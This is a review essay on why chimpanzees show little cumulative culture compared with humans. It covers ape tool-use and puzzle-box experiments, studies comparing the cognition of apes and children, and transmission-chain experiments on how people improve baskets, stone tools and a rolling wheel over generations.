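Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2013), in *Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees*, gave nine chimpanzees in Kyoto a flexible tube and a bottle of juice behind a small hole. Four used the tube as a straw. The other five dipped it and licked the end, which got them less than 2 millilitres a minute, compared with more than 100 by sucking. None of the five discovered sucking during five daily sessions alone. All five eventually switched, four after watching a chimpanzee that sucked and one after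 watching a person, and none went back to dipping.

Both methods used the same tool in the same hole, so the demonstrator can't merely have drawn attention to the right place. But sucking is no more complicated than dipping, and it replaced dipping instead of building on it. Three of the five chimpanzees had stopped dipping before they saw sucking, and the other two switched before the demonstrator had finished her juice, so they had little chance to compare results. Yamamoto and colleagues took this as support for the idea that chimpanzees copy when dissatisfied.

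In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, Davis, Vale and colleagues (2016) varied how dissatisfied chimpanzees were with the method they had learned. They taught chimpanzees to get a token, worth one grape, out of a long transparent box by lifting four lids in turn and poking the token along to the far end. After each chimpanzee had done this at least 20 times, 11 of them watched a companion lift only one lid and take the token out through a door near the start. In ten hours, two of the 11 switched to the shorter method.

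The researchers then put the token in a dent in the floor. The old method now worked only about a quarter of the time, while pulling the door was enough by itself. Five of the 11 chimpanzees used the door, and four more did so after a person also demonstrated it. Among eight chimpanzees that had no trained model, only one discovered this method.

Finally, the researchers moved the token back to its original place, where the quick method again required a chimpanzee to lift a lid, poke the token and pull the door. Seven of the 11 now did this, including five that had failed to learn it from the model at the start. They could combine steps they already knew, though most had not added an unfamiliar step to a routine that worked.

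Chimpanzees did add unfamiliar steps in an experiment that Gillian Vale and colleagues published in 2017. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes how they offered groups a container of juice and various tools. The best was a folded tube, which a chimpanzee had to straighten and open by unscrewing a valve before drinking. In three groups with one trained user each, 7 of the 18 other chimpanzees learned to prepare and drink through the tube within ten hours, and five more drank through tubes that others had prepared. In three groups without a trained user, 2 of 25 unscrewed the valve and neither drank. Simpler tools worked at first but did badly once the juice ran low, so dissatisfaction may have helped here too.

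When the researchers later covered the juice so that only the tube would reach it, two males in one of the groups without a trained user worked out the full method. One knew how to unscrew the valve, and the other had learned to drink through a tube that a companion had opened. Each learned the step he lacked by watching the other. Five chimpanzees that faced the covered container from the beginning made no progress in 30 hours, which suggests that practice with simpler tools had prepared the two males.

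This is probably the closest that captive chimpanzees have come to accumulation, because the result combined discoveries by different animals. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* points out that some chimpanzees without a trained demonstrator eventually found the whole sequence, so an individual may be able to invent it alone. In this case, however, the two males had help from each other.

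### Many inventions that went nowhere

*Why do chimpanzees have diverse behavioral repertoires yet lack more complex cultures?*, by Vale, McGuigan and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that gave chimpanzees much more room to build on one another's discoveries. It tested 53 chimpanzees, 45 in eight groups and eight alone, with a box that had four shelves, each further away or harder to empty than the last. A chimpanzee could reach the carrot on the first shelf by hand and the orange on the second with a stick. The apple on the third required a longer tool, which the chimpanzee could make by joining or unfolding pieces, and the strawberry on the fourth was meant to be retrieved with a hooked tool.

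The groups had eight hours with the box, and their members produced 140 inventions. The researchers counted an invention the first time a chimpanzee succeeded in a way it had not seen before. Chimpanzees that had watched later used only 27 of these, including about a third of the methods that used hands alone but only 11 of the 94 that used tools. Of the 42 chimpanzees that took part in groups, 29 emptied the first shelf and 20 the second, but only four got the apple with a joined tool.

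Nearly all this success came from chimpanzees that had joined tools in experiments years earlier, and their companions did not learn the technique from them. In the first hour, the only chimpanzee to make a joined tool and get the apple with it was tested alone. Groups therefore achieved nothing more complex than an individual could, which is the relevant comparison for judging accumulation.

Children in groups reached the third and fourth shelves on a version of the same box, while children tested alone did not. However, according to *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, the lone children did not have the same amount of time as the groups.

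### Poor copying, old habits or too little reason to change

Chimpanzees may have failed to improve because they copy badly. The best evidence comes from a second part of the 2012 experiment, in which Dean and colleagues trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to solve all three stages. They report that these females reached the last stage about 150 times per three-hour session, over eight sessions, yet the later solutions did not spread. In half the sessions, only the last stage held food. Companions that stuck to the first stage then got no food from it, so satisfaction with a method that already worked can't easily explain their failure, although some may have eaten grapes they took from others.

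Poor copying can't be the whole explanation, because many chimpanzees learned to open and use the folded tube. Their copying may be poor mainly for some kinds of action. Vale, McGuigan and colleagues note that wild chimpanzees usually make tools by removing material, as when they strip leaves from a stem, and seldom by joining pieces. The difficulty with the third shelf may have been in constructing the tool.

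Attachment to a known method explains the token experiment better. Chimpanzees that had ignored the door for ten hours started using it when the old method began to fail, so they had been able to learn it all along. Vale, McGuigan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Davis's team which suggests that this attachment depends on complexity. Chimpanzees gave up simple methods fairly readily but were reluctant to exchange one complex routine for another, which would make improvement harder as a technology became more complex. Even seeing a tool in use may narrow what a chimpanzee does with it. In *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees*, chimpanzees that had watched a companion drink through a straw were less likely to try using it as a stick to push food out of a tube.

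Dean and colleagues rejected conservatism as an explanation because chimpanzees rewarded at every stage explored the box no less than those whose early rewards had stopped. That is evidence against mere contentment with the early rewards, but an animal can also repeat a habit after the rewards stop. In the same data, 34 per cent of the children's actions departed from their first solution, compared with 6 per cent of the chimpanzees'. Dean and colleagues attributed this gap to the children's greater success, since reaching the later stages requires trying something new. But the children could equally have been more successful because they were more willing to try something new.

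The incentive may also have been too small. Chimpanzees switched from dipping to sucking when sucking brought in juice at least 50 times as fast, but most did not switch to using the door, which saved some effort when their existing method already worked. Yet chimpanzees do notice better food. At the 2012 box, they poked stalks through the smell holes 29 times, always at the best reward available. Orangutans have built more complex techniques out of simpler ones, but *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* stresses that they did so after experimenters restricted their earlier solutions. If apes change only when a method fails, they will miss modest improvements to methods that work, and a long technological history probably includes many such improvements.

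### Changes that take longer than an experiment

In all these studies, the animals had to replace a habit they had already formed. Over generations, a skill can improve without this, because young animals have no habit to break and can start with the newest method in use around them. Marshall-Pescini and Whiten describe how researchers gave Coula nuts to the chimpanzees of Bossou, which already cracked oil-palm nuts. One adult female cracked the new nuts at once, and two juveniles aged five and six joined her within days, while other adults tended to ignore her. The practice spread through the whole community over the next ten years, but a 30-hour experiment would have made the group look conservative.

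The chimpanzees applied an old technique to a new food, coula nuts, so they did not improve the technique itself. But the case shows that adults who resist a change can delay it without preventing it. Young chimpanzees can be inflexible too, since those that kept dipping for honey were all under eight.

The samples are also narrow. The 2012 box, the token experiment and the four shelves all tested chimpanzees at one research centre in Texas, and those tested in groups with the shelves were 33 years old on average. The experimenters designed each apparatus with only a few steps, so even complete success would have shown only a small improvement, up to a fixed limit. A wild community that adopted one lasting improvement a century would have cumulative culture, but studies this short would probably not detect it.

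Experimenters could test this more directly by replacing experienced animals one at a time with young ones that haven't learned the task, much as the pigeon researchers did. Newcomers would then see the improved method before they had settled on a poorer one, and the researchers could measure whether the group kept using its best method after the animal that invented it was replaced.

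## Memory, reasoning and social skills compared in apes and children

A chimpanzee that fails to learn a better way of opening a puzzle-box may have forgotten a step, misunderstood how the box works or missed what its companion was trying to do. Because the task requires memory, reasoning and social skills at once, researchers have also tested these abilities separately to find out where apes and children differ.

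### Sixteen tasks for three species

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school, so formal education had not yet influenced their thinking. A human experimenter worked with each participant for three to five hours over several days.

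Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world, including tracking a hidden reward as it moved and choosing a tool that would work. The other six were social, and included following someone's gaze and using another's cues to find hidden food.

The children and chimpanzees both got 68 per cent of the physical trials right, but the children got 74 per cent of the social trials right, compared with the chimpanzees' 36 per cent. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin in both domains.

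| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding attention and goals | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved specialised social skills, while two-year-olds still understand the physical world much as apes do.

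However, the averages depend heavily on a few trials. The score for learning from a demonstration comes from just three trials, each with a different problem. Because the overall social score is the mean of three scales, these trials account for about two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees. The lead averages 38 percentage points across all three scales, but 20 across the other two. The chimpanzees that learned to work the peanut box at Chimfunshi had first been close by for at least nine successes, so three short trials may reveal little about what apes can learn from others.

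The tie on causality is just as fragile. Children did better on three of the four causal tasks, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. Chimpanzees made up the difference in a single trial, in which 74 per cent of them and 23 per cent of the children used a stick to get an out-of-reach reward. Without that trial, children would score 80 per cent on causality and chimpanzees 63 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that the distinctive human ability might be to understand hidden causes in general, including other people's goals.

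### Attending and acting together

Tomasello, who took part in the study, has offered the cultural intelligence hypothesis as one explanation for such results. It holds that children's early social skills let them absorb what their group knows, and that this knowledge transforms the rest of their thinking. On this view, human adults are better than apes at mathematics because they have learned number words and written numerals from others, and a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

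Tomasello describes those social skills as shared intentionality, the ability and desire to pursue goals and attend to things jointly. When a parent holds up a tool, a child who understands that they are both looking at it can interpret the gesture as meant for the child's benefit, and may learn more than from just seeing the tool. Tomasello and his colleagues suggest that these abilities evolved to support complex joint activities such as hunting and gathering.

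The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that children will overtake apes in social skills before physical skills. Results from the test battery broadly confirmed this, except on the causal tasks. The shared intentionality hypothesis predicts more narrowly that apes will fail to form joint goals even when they understand what others see and want. The battery did not test this, because an ape can follow a gaze without sharing a goal. Warneken and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees on shared intentionality, but they tested only three chimpanzees, and critics dispute their conclusion.

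### Were the tests fair to apes?

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to the way researchers usually compare apes and children. They examined nine direct comparisons, including those by Herrmann's and Warneken's teams. In all nine, the apes were in cages and the children were not. The groups also differed in upbringing, recruitment and testing procedures, and in eight of the nine comparisons they differed in age. Herrmann's chimpanzees, for example, were between 3 and 21 years old.

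Details of procedure can strongly affect the results. In one of the nine studies, about half of the one-year-olds pointed to a toy less than two metres away without moving closer. The apes saw food six metres away, and all of them went as close as they could before gesturing. The researchers inferred that only humans understand what they and another person both know. But when Leavens and colleagues offered 166 chimpanzees food at about the same distance as the children's toy, roughly half gestured without moving closer.

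Herrmann and colleagues anticipated the objection that human testers put apes at a disadvantage. They wrote that earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no significant difference between apes dealing with a person and apes dealing with another ape. In their study, the children were shyer than the apes, and apes that were more at ease with new people and objects did no better on the social tasks.

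The chimpanzees matched the children on the physical tasks. This weakens the objections about cages, age and recruitment, because a general handicap should have lowered those scores too. Upbringing is harder to dismiss because it could affect the social tasks in particular. The German toddlers had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over, whereas people had cared for the sanctuary apes but had not raised them as family members.

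Some apes have been raised more like human children. In another of the nine studies, by Tomasello's group, children did better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. But Leavens found that two of the apes who had grown up with people, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, did about as well as the children. Leavens and colleagues also cite, as a refutation of Herrmann's study, one by Russell and colleagues in which apes raised with rich human communication outscored other captive apes, especially on communication tasks.

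Much of captive apes' trouble with pointing therefore seems to come from a lack of experience. It is less clear how far experience can explain the larger gap in learning from a demonstration.

### More capacity of every kind

Other researchers look for the difference outside social skills. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans can process more information of every kind. They define information capacity as how much information a mind can store, and pass between systems such as memory and attention, in a given time. They propose that human evolution raised this capacity for all kinds of information by packing more neurons into the cortex.

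Cantlon and Piantadosi call most rival theories "silver bullets" because each singles out one special skill, such as imitation or grammar, as the key to human thought. Tests of those skills also require memory and attention, so a species with less capacity will do worse on all of them, and a difference in general capacity could be mistaken for a difference in one skill. They interpret the results of a puzzle-box experiment by Dean and colleagues this way. The experiment tested children, chimpanzees and capuchins, and only the longest solution clearly separated the children from the others.

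Some of their best evidence comes from tasks with no social content. In one, subjects look for food under the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, children aged three to five took about 203, and six-year-olds took about 96. Evolved social skills should be of little use in this task. But the comparison doesn't isolate biological differences, since children come to it with language and years of games and instruction.

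Herrmann's results don't fit this account well. A general increase in capacity should have helped the children with space and quantities, but chimpanzees did just as well. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that capacity grows during childhood, so a two-year-old may have little of the adult advantage. They also argue that learning from others takes more capacity than learning alone, because the learner can't set the pace. Both points are plausible, but if two-year-olds have so little extra capacity, it is hard to see how it could put them so far ahead at learning from a demonstration.

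If a social task and a physical task require the same amount of information processing, the account predicts that the difference in performance between species will be the same on both. No study seems to have tested this. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that researchers have rarely compared how fast different species learn alone and from others, and that information capacity is hard to measure directly.

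*Primate Memory* (Matsuzawa, 2021) describes a task in which numerals appear on a touchscreen and white squares then cover them. The participant has to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. When five numerals appeared for as little as a fifth of a second, three young chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute did much better than university students. One of them, Ayumu, could manage nine numerals when they stayed visible until he touched the first. Matsuzawa reports that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy at this, even after long practice.

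Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that chimpanzees with a year of practice scored 65 per cent in tests with six briefly shown numerals, while people scored 80 per cent. They add that people usually do much better than other primates on memory tasks. Ayumu's performance shows that this advantage does not extend to every kind of memory, but it does not refute a general human advantage.

### Remembering what came first

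Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist propose, more specifically, that only humans accurately remember the order of events. They suggest that in other animals each event leaves a memory trace that fades with time. After a green light and then a red one, an animal has a weaker trace of green than of red, but no record of their order. In 2017 they analysed more than 100 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals confused short sequences in the way expected if their memories were fading traces, even after thousands of trials. By then, no experiment had tested the idea on great apes.

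In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested four bonobos. A screen showed blue then yellow, yellow then blue, or the same colour twice. Two of the bonobos had to press a left-hand button after blue-yellow and a right-hand button after any other sequence. For the other two, yellow-blue was the sequence that required the left-hand button. After an average of 2,370 trials, the bonobos were still performing at about chance, whereas five students reached about 80 per cent correct within 20 to 28 trials.

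One apparent exception, a bonobo named Kanzi, chose correctly 61 to 63 per cent of the time on all four sequences, but this is weak evidence that he had learned the order. After a mistake, the computer repeated the same sequence until the bonobo got it right, and the researchers included these repeats in the score. A bonobo that guessed at first and switched buttons after each mistake would score about 67 per cent without telling any sequences apart.

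The bonobos also had trouble remembering single colours. Two of them saw a blue or yellow square and then had to pick the matching one. They were right 85 to 88 per cent of the time with no delay, but no better than chance after ten seconds. Humans can do such tasks without error after two days. Lind and colleagues also tested directly whether bonobos' memories behave like fading traces, but the results were inconclusive.

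Apes remember some things for longer. *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and orangutans saw a person hide two tools on four occasions, and three years later had to remember where the useful one was. Lind and colleagues accept that apes can form other kinds of long-term memory. Their claim is about arbitrary events with no consequences of their own, and Ayumu's memory for numerals isn't evidence against it because the numerals all appeared at once.

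### Does the order have to make sense?

The sequence-memory account predicts that apes will fail even with sequences of only two events, which should put little strain on general capacity. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, suspected that apes fail because the sequences are meaningless. In their test, an experimenter put two items, each either food or a ball of paper towel, into an upright tube on top of a box. If the towel went in first and the food second, the towel held the food in the tube. Without a towel below it, food fell into the box, out of reach. The participant could then point to the tube or choose a smaller reward from another container.

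In the causal version, the experimenter turned the tube over, and any food it held fell out. In the arbitrary version, the reward came from a separate box, but still only after the sequence of towel then food. Children played for tokens instead of food. They chose correctly 78 per cent of the time in the causal version and 52 per cent in the arbitrary version, where performance did not improve between the ages of three and ten. Adults also did better in the causal version (81 per cent, compared with 69 per cent).

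No chimpanzee reached the standard for success within the planned 300 trials of the causal version, but one, Masindi, did so after 324. None completed the arbitrary version, so the experiment provides no direct comparison between the two versions in apes. Masindi may also have solved the task by picturing the towel blocking the tube and keeping track of what was inside, without remembering the order.

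That possibility matters for real tool use. When a chimpanzee at Goualougo drives a stout stick into the ground, it makes a hole for the thin stem, so a learner can see from the state of the nest what to do next. An accurate memory for order would be more important for a procedure such as removing poison from a root, where the learner can't see what each step has achieved.

Kanzi provides further evidence that apes can make some use of order. Years earlier, researchers had compared his understanding of spoken English with a two-year-old child's. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, he could tell a request to put water in some coke from a request to put coke in some water. These requests contain almost the same words in a different order, but unlike flashes of colour, they describe actions he could picture.

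The results are still compatible with a weaker version of the sequence-memory account. Apes are probably much worse than human adults at learning arbitrary order, but young children are not very good at it either. Reindl and colleagues suggest that people learn to look for sequences partly from music, counting and other features of their culture.

### Understanding how tools work

In 2020 François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argued that researchers studying cumulative technology had focused too much on social learning and too little on technical reasoning, the ability to predict how objects will act on one another from their physical properties. A person who understands why a hook holds a fish can make another hook without copying every movement, and can think of ways to improve it.

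Seed and Tomasello (2010) write that nearly all researchers agree that primates perceive the same basic world of objects in space, but disagree more about how well primates understand causes. One common test is the trap-tube, in which an animal uses a stick to get food out of a tube without letting the food fall into a hole. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees that learned to avoid the trap could do so again with a similar tube, but not with one that looked very different. Children can apply what they have learned to rotated and rearranged tubes by age four or five.

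Everyday tool use shows a similar difference. Chimpanzees have about 20 kinds of tool, the most of any non-human species, but wild animals seldom use one tool to make another. Cantlon and Piantadosi also attribute this to capacity, since making a tool with a tool requires keeping track of more objects and actions.

Herrmann's causal tasks give some support to the technical reasoning explanation, because children were ahead of apes on most of them at two and a half. But the children were much further ahead at learning from a demonstration. Children also learn to use many tools from other people well before they start inventing their own at around seven or eight. Social learning therefore seems to come first in children's development, though understanding causes could help them make sense of what they see.

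If Osiurak and Reynaud are right, people with better technical reasoning should improve tools more, even when they are no better at copying or reading intentions. Comparisons between apes and children can't easily test this. Experimenters have studied it in chains of people who pass artefacts from one to the next, but their results conflict.

### Learning to learn from others

All these accounts tend to treat the skills that separate humans from apes as largely products of genetic evolution. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children learn many of these skills from other people, much as they learn to read. She calls such skills cognitive gadgets.

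Heyes's main example is imitation. A child can see someone else frown but usually only feels its own frown, so to copy the expression it has to connect the sight with the feeling. According to *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of Heyes's book, she explains imitation by associative learning, the ordinary process by which animals link things that occur together. A baby sees a frown while feeling one when an adult copies its expression or when it looks in a mirror. With enough of these links, the child can imitate.

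*The cultural evolution of teaching* applies the idea to teaching, and *Knowing Ourselves Together* applies it to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thoughts. Heyes allows for some inborn differences between humans and apes, a "genetic starter kit" that includes greater social tolerance, more attention to other people, and better general learning and self-control.

Birch and Heyes (2021), in *The cultural evolution of cultural evolution*, use this idea to explain how cumulative culture began. They distinguish two ways in which a skill can spread. In the slow one, people with a useful skill raise more children, who learn it from them. In the fast one, a skill spreads because more learners choose to copy the people who have it, whether or not those people have more children. They propose five steps from one to the other:

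1. Children learn useful skills mainly from their parents, and these skills spread slowly.
2. Children also learn whom to watch by following their parents' gaze.
3. Better general thinking, perhaps by about 700,000 years ago, allows people to form explicit rules, such as learning stone-working from whoever makes the most symmetrical tools.
4. Learners seek out the best practitioners, so small improvements spread quickly, even if nobody recognises them as improvements.
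5. Groups whose members imitate well attract newcomers, whose children then learn to imitate well too.

Much of this is conjecture, because the people it describes left only bones and stones. Birch and Heyes write that researchers had not yet asked whether other animals can learn from their elders whom to watch. They also found no evidence of explicit rules about whom to copy in animals, or in children under four or five. *Limited evidence for executive function load impairing selective copying in a win-stay lose-shift task* reports an experiment in which adults decided what to copy while a second task occupied part of their attention. There was little sign that the second task made them choose worse, which gives little support to the idea that copying wisely depends on deliberate thought.

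Heyes's account predicts that imitation will depend on experience, so an ape raised like a human child should gain much of the skill. If imitation were an innate faculty found only in humans, such an ape should not acquire it.

### What human-reared apes can and can't learn

Results from apes raised by people partly support this prediction. In a 1993 experiment by Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Kruger, such apes copied actions about as well as two-year-olds. Two such apes, Chantek and Erika, did as well as children with pointing. These results are good evidence that part of what researchers had taken for a difference between species comes from upbringing.

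But a human upbringing doesn't give apes everything that it gives children. Over nine months, the child compared with Kanzi went from an average of 1.9 units of meaning per utterance to 3.2, while Kanzi stayed at about 1.2. Kanzi followed some quite complex requests, but struggled when he had to keep two objects in mind, as when asked to give someone the peas and the sweet potatoes. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this to limited capacity.

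Heyes could attribute it to the starter kit, which includes better memory and attention. Her account and theirs are close on this point, and raising more apes would probably not distinguish between the two. Raising them would also be hard to justify. The University of Portsmouth's *Apes abilities misunderstood by decades of poor science* describes having humans adopt apes as the clearest comparison available but notes that it raises many ethical issues.

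A more informative study would compare children whose caregivers seldom copy their expressions with children whose caregivers often do. If Heyes is right, the children who are copied less should be worse at imitating movements they can't see themselves make, whereas the two groups should differ little if imitation is largely innate.

The case for innate copying skills also needs more evidence. Its supporters often cite experiments in which infants copy useless actions. These experiments show that children are ready to copy, but *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* points out that most research of this kind does not directly test whether humans have a biological adaptation for copying.

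### When a little more makes a different kind of mind

A modest increase in one ability can let a learner do something it previously could not. Cantlon and Piantadosi illustrate this with the sequence ABAB. A learner that can hold all four letters in mind can see that AB repeats and continue the pattern indefinitely. A learner that can hold only three sees ABA, which is too short to show AB repeating. In their computer model, learners with room for fewer than four or five items could find hardly any patterns and had to memorise each sequence separately.

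Computer scientists have similarly proved that a computer can recognise only the simplest class of patterns if its memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer. Such proofs show that a quantitative change can have a qualitative effect, but not that this happened in human evolution.

Apes trained to use symbols provide more direct evidence. Chimpanzees usually fail to match pairs of objects by whether the objects within each pair are the same or different. After researchers taught them tokens for "same" and "different", some succeeded. A token lets a chimpanzee treat a relation between two objects as a single item, which leaves less to keep in mind. These chimpanzees succeeded without a new faculty for reasoning, but people had to invent the tokens and teach the chimpanzees to use them.

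According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, Heyes also thinks that small changes to ape-like cognition were enough to start the cultural processes that produced the rest of human cognition. A computer model in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* suggests that a take-off like the human one is likely only under a narrow range of conditions, so a species could be quite close to meeting them and show little sign of it.

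It is hard to infer the cause of human culture from test scores, because even if apes show some skill at every component, humans may have crossed a threshold that apes have not. In Herrmann's battery, the largest gap between children and chimpanzees was in learning from a demonstration, where children scored 86 per cent and chimpanzees 10. In judging which tools would work, the scores were 71 and 61. But if technology develops rapidly once causal understanding passes some threshold, this smaller gap could matter more.

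## What people and other animals need in order to improve a skill over generations

Comparing apes with children can show which abilities differ, but not which of those cumulative culture requires. To test what is required, experimenters pass a skill along a series of learners while withholding something that theorists consider essential, such as the chance to watch an expert at work. If the skill still improves, whatever they withheld was not necessary for improving that skill.

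Experiments on this question usually use a transmission chain, in which one participant attempts a task, the next learns from that attempt and makes another, and so on. Each position in the chain counts as a "generation", though it may last only a few minutes. Experimenters vary what one participant can learn from another and compare how much the chains improve. They also need a comparison group of people who work by themselves, each making as many attempts as a chain has members, because practice alone might produce the same gain.

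### Aeroplanes and baskets

In 2009 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen used this design to test whether people need imitation or teaching to improve paper aeroplanes. As Zwirner and Thornton describe the experiment, some participants could watch others folding, some were taught, and some saw only the finished planes. The planes improved under all these conditions, and seeing only the finished planes was as effective as watching or being taught.

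Making a paper plane was an easy task for learners who saw only results, because most people have made one before and the folds stay visible. Zwirner and Thornton therefore chose a less familiar task. Participants had five minutes to build a basket from 13 materials, including newspaper, string and drinking straws, and then used it to carry as much rice as they dared over five metres. There were ten chains of six people for each kind of social learning, and another ten people each made six baskets alone.

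The baskets carried more rice over the generations in every condition, with no significant difference between conditions. People who saw only finished baskets copied them less closely, changing more of the materials from one basket to the next. But builders who knew how well the last basket had performed changed more when it had performed badly. Loose copying may do little harm if learners mostly change the designs that work badly.

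Teaching made baskets less likely to break, a benefit that the weight of rice did not measure. Excluding the first basket in each set, 1 of 50 baskets broke in the taught chains, compared with 10 when people watched others build, 14 when they saw only baskets and 15 when they worked alone. A weak joint may look sound until someone loads the basket, and a teacher who has tested one can warn the next builder.

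In other experiments, imitation seemed to matter more. In one, people built weight-bearing devices from clay and reeds, and the devices improved only in chains where people could watch others build. However, those who saw only the finished devices weren't told how well the devices had worked, so they had less information for choosing what to copy. In another, people who could see how others made virtual fishing nets did better than people working alone, but those who saw only the nets did not. Here too, all participants improved with practice.

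### When teaching starts to matter

These tasks differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show why teaching mattered in some and not in others. *The value of teaching increases with tool complexity in cumulative cultural evolution* (Lucas, Kings and colleagues, 2020) used the same procedure to compare two tools, a floating container made from a sheet of waterproof paper and a carrier made from 30 pipe-cleaners. Both had to hold as many marbles as possible.

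The tools differed in causal opacity, which is how hard it is to tell from a finished tool how it was made. Folded paper is easy to inspect, but the fuzz on pipe-cleaners hides where they join. In pilot tests, people could reproduce the paper containers by looking at them but needed the original maker's help to reproduce the pipe-cleaner carriers accurately.

The main experiment had 600 people in chains of ten, and another 24 who each made ten tools alone. Depending on the condition, members of the chains had seven minutes to inspect earlier tools, watch others build or receive spoken teaching. The paper containers improved at much the same rate in every condition. With pipe-cleaners, the taught chains improved as fast as people working alone, while the other chains improved more slowly.

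Teaching had a modest advantage. Chains whose members were taught improved significantly faster than chains whose members watched, but not significantly faster than chains whose members inspected finished tools. Those who watched were also at a disadvantage because the timing prevented them from seeing one building session from start to finish.

Teaching had a clearer effect after somebody made an unusually good carrier. The next carriers tended to be worse, as one would expect if a very good result is partly luck, but the drop was smaller in taught chains than in the others. Teaching therefore helped people keep good designs, which is known as the ratchet effect, but only for the tool that was hard to copy by eye.

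Knots show a similar pattern. Lucas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could copy simple knots from the finished product but needed an expert's teaching for complex ones. The experiment tested only copying, though, and success at copying does not always lead to improvement. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* reports that children copied successfully, but *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* reports that children did not build up improvements in an open-ended construction task.

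### Striking flakes from stone

Stone flaking is harder to learn from the finished product than making either kind of marble-carrier. The toolmaker has to hit a stone core with the right force, at a suitable angle and distance from its edge. A finished flake reveals little about the force, and even a close observer can't feel the blow. Beginners tend to misjudge the force, according to *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (Montrey and Shultz, 2020).

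In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (2015), Thomas Morgan and colleagues tested how well 184 adults could pass on the skill of making Oldowan tools, the simple flaked stones that appear from about 2.5 million years ago. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* lists the five conditions:

1. Learners worked backwards from the product, by reverse engineering.
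2. They learned from a tutor who did not teach.
3. The tutor gave basic teaching, with only rudimentary visual communication.
4. The tutor could also use gestures.
5. The tutor could use both gestures and speech.

Across six measures, teaching improved transmission, especially when it included language. Watching without teaching did not help. This is the best experimental evidence that some skills need more than imitation. The evidence is stronger for teaching in general than for speech, because the advantage of speech over gesture was not statistically significant and each condition had only six to eight series of learners.

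The experiment is also better evidence about how a skill is lost than about how it accumulates. The chains started with a skilled toolmaker, and Zwirner and Thornton point out that performance did not improve along them. Teaching only slowed the decline. These beginners also had little time to learn a specialised craft, whereas an ancient toolmaker could have watched and practised for years. The results make it plausible that teaching is needed to preserve the skill when time is short, but they don't show whether long practice could replace teaching.

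### A faster wheel, but no better understanding

People who improve baskets without being taught may do so because they understand how baskets work, as defenders of technical reasoning would expect. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a device can improve over generations while its makers' understanding of it stays the same.

The experiment used a wheel with four spokes, which rolled on its axle down a sloping track about a metre long. Participants could fix a weight at any of 12 positions on each spoke, giving 12⁴, or 20,736, possible arrangements. The wheel's moment of inertia and centre of mass determined how quickly it reached the bottom. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up more easily. A wheel whose centre of mass starts high and towards the downhill side accelerates faster at first. The best design is a compromise,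 because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

French university students formed 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first person saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more if their own wheels and their successor's were fast. Afterwards, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would win, or whether the two would tie.

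| | First generation | Fifth generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average speed on the last attempt | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
| Average score for understanding, out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The increase in speed is equivalent to cutting the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have travelled at about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved around 70 per cent of the possible improvement. Scores for understanding hardly changed. Random guessing among the three answers would have earned about 3.3.

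In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person. This did not noticeably change how fast the wheels improved. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, and only six one covering both. The other 18 received something irrelevant. Those told about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, which gave them little chance to discover the effect of the centre of mass. They understood inertia better than people without a theory, but understood the centre of mass less well. The reverse was true of those told about the centre of mass.

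An explanation can therefore narrow a learner's search as well as guide it. Teaching helped with pipe-cleaners because the teachers had something useful to pass on, whereas most of the wheel-builders knew at most half the answer.

### What the wheel leaves open

The improvement probably came from people keeping the faster arrangements and adjusting them. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* similarly concludes from this kind of work that selective copying of successful solutions is enough. But the students tended to keep the wheel's centre of mass in the middle or move it towards the upper right, where it helps, rather than adjusting the wheel at random. Derex and colleagues accept that such intuitions sped up the improvement.

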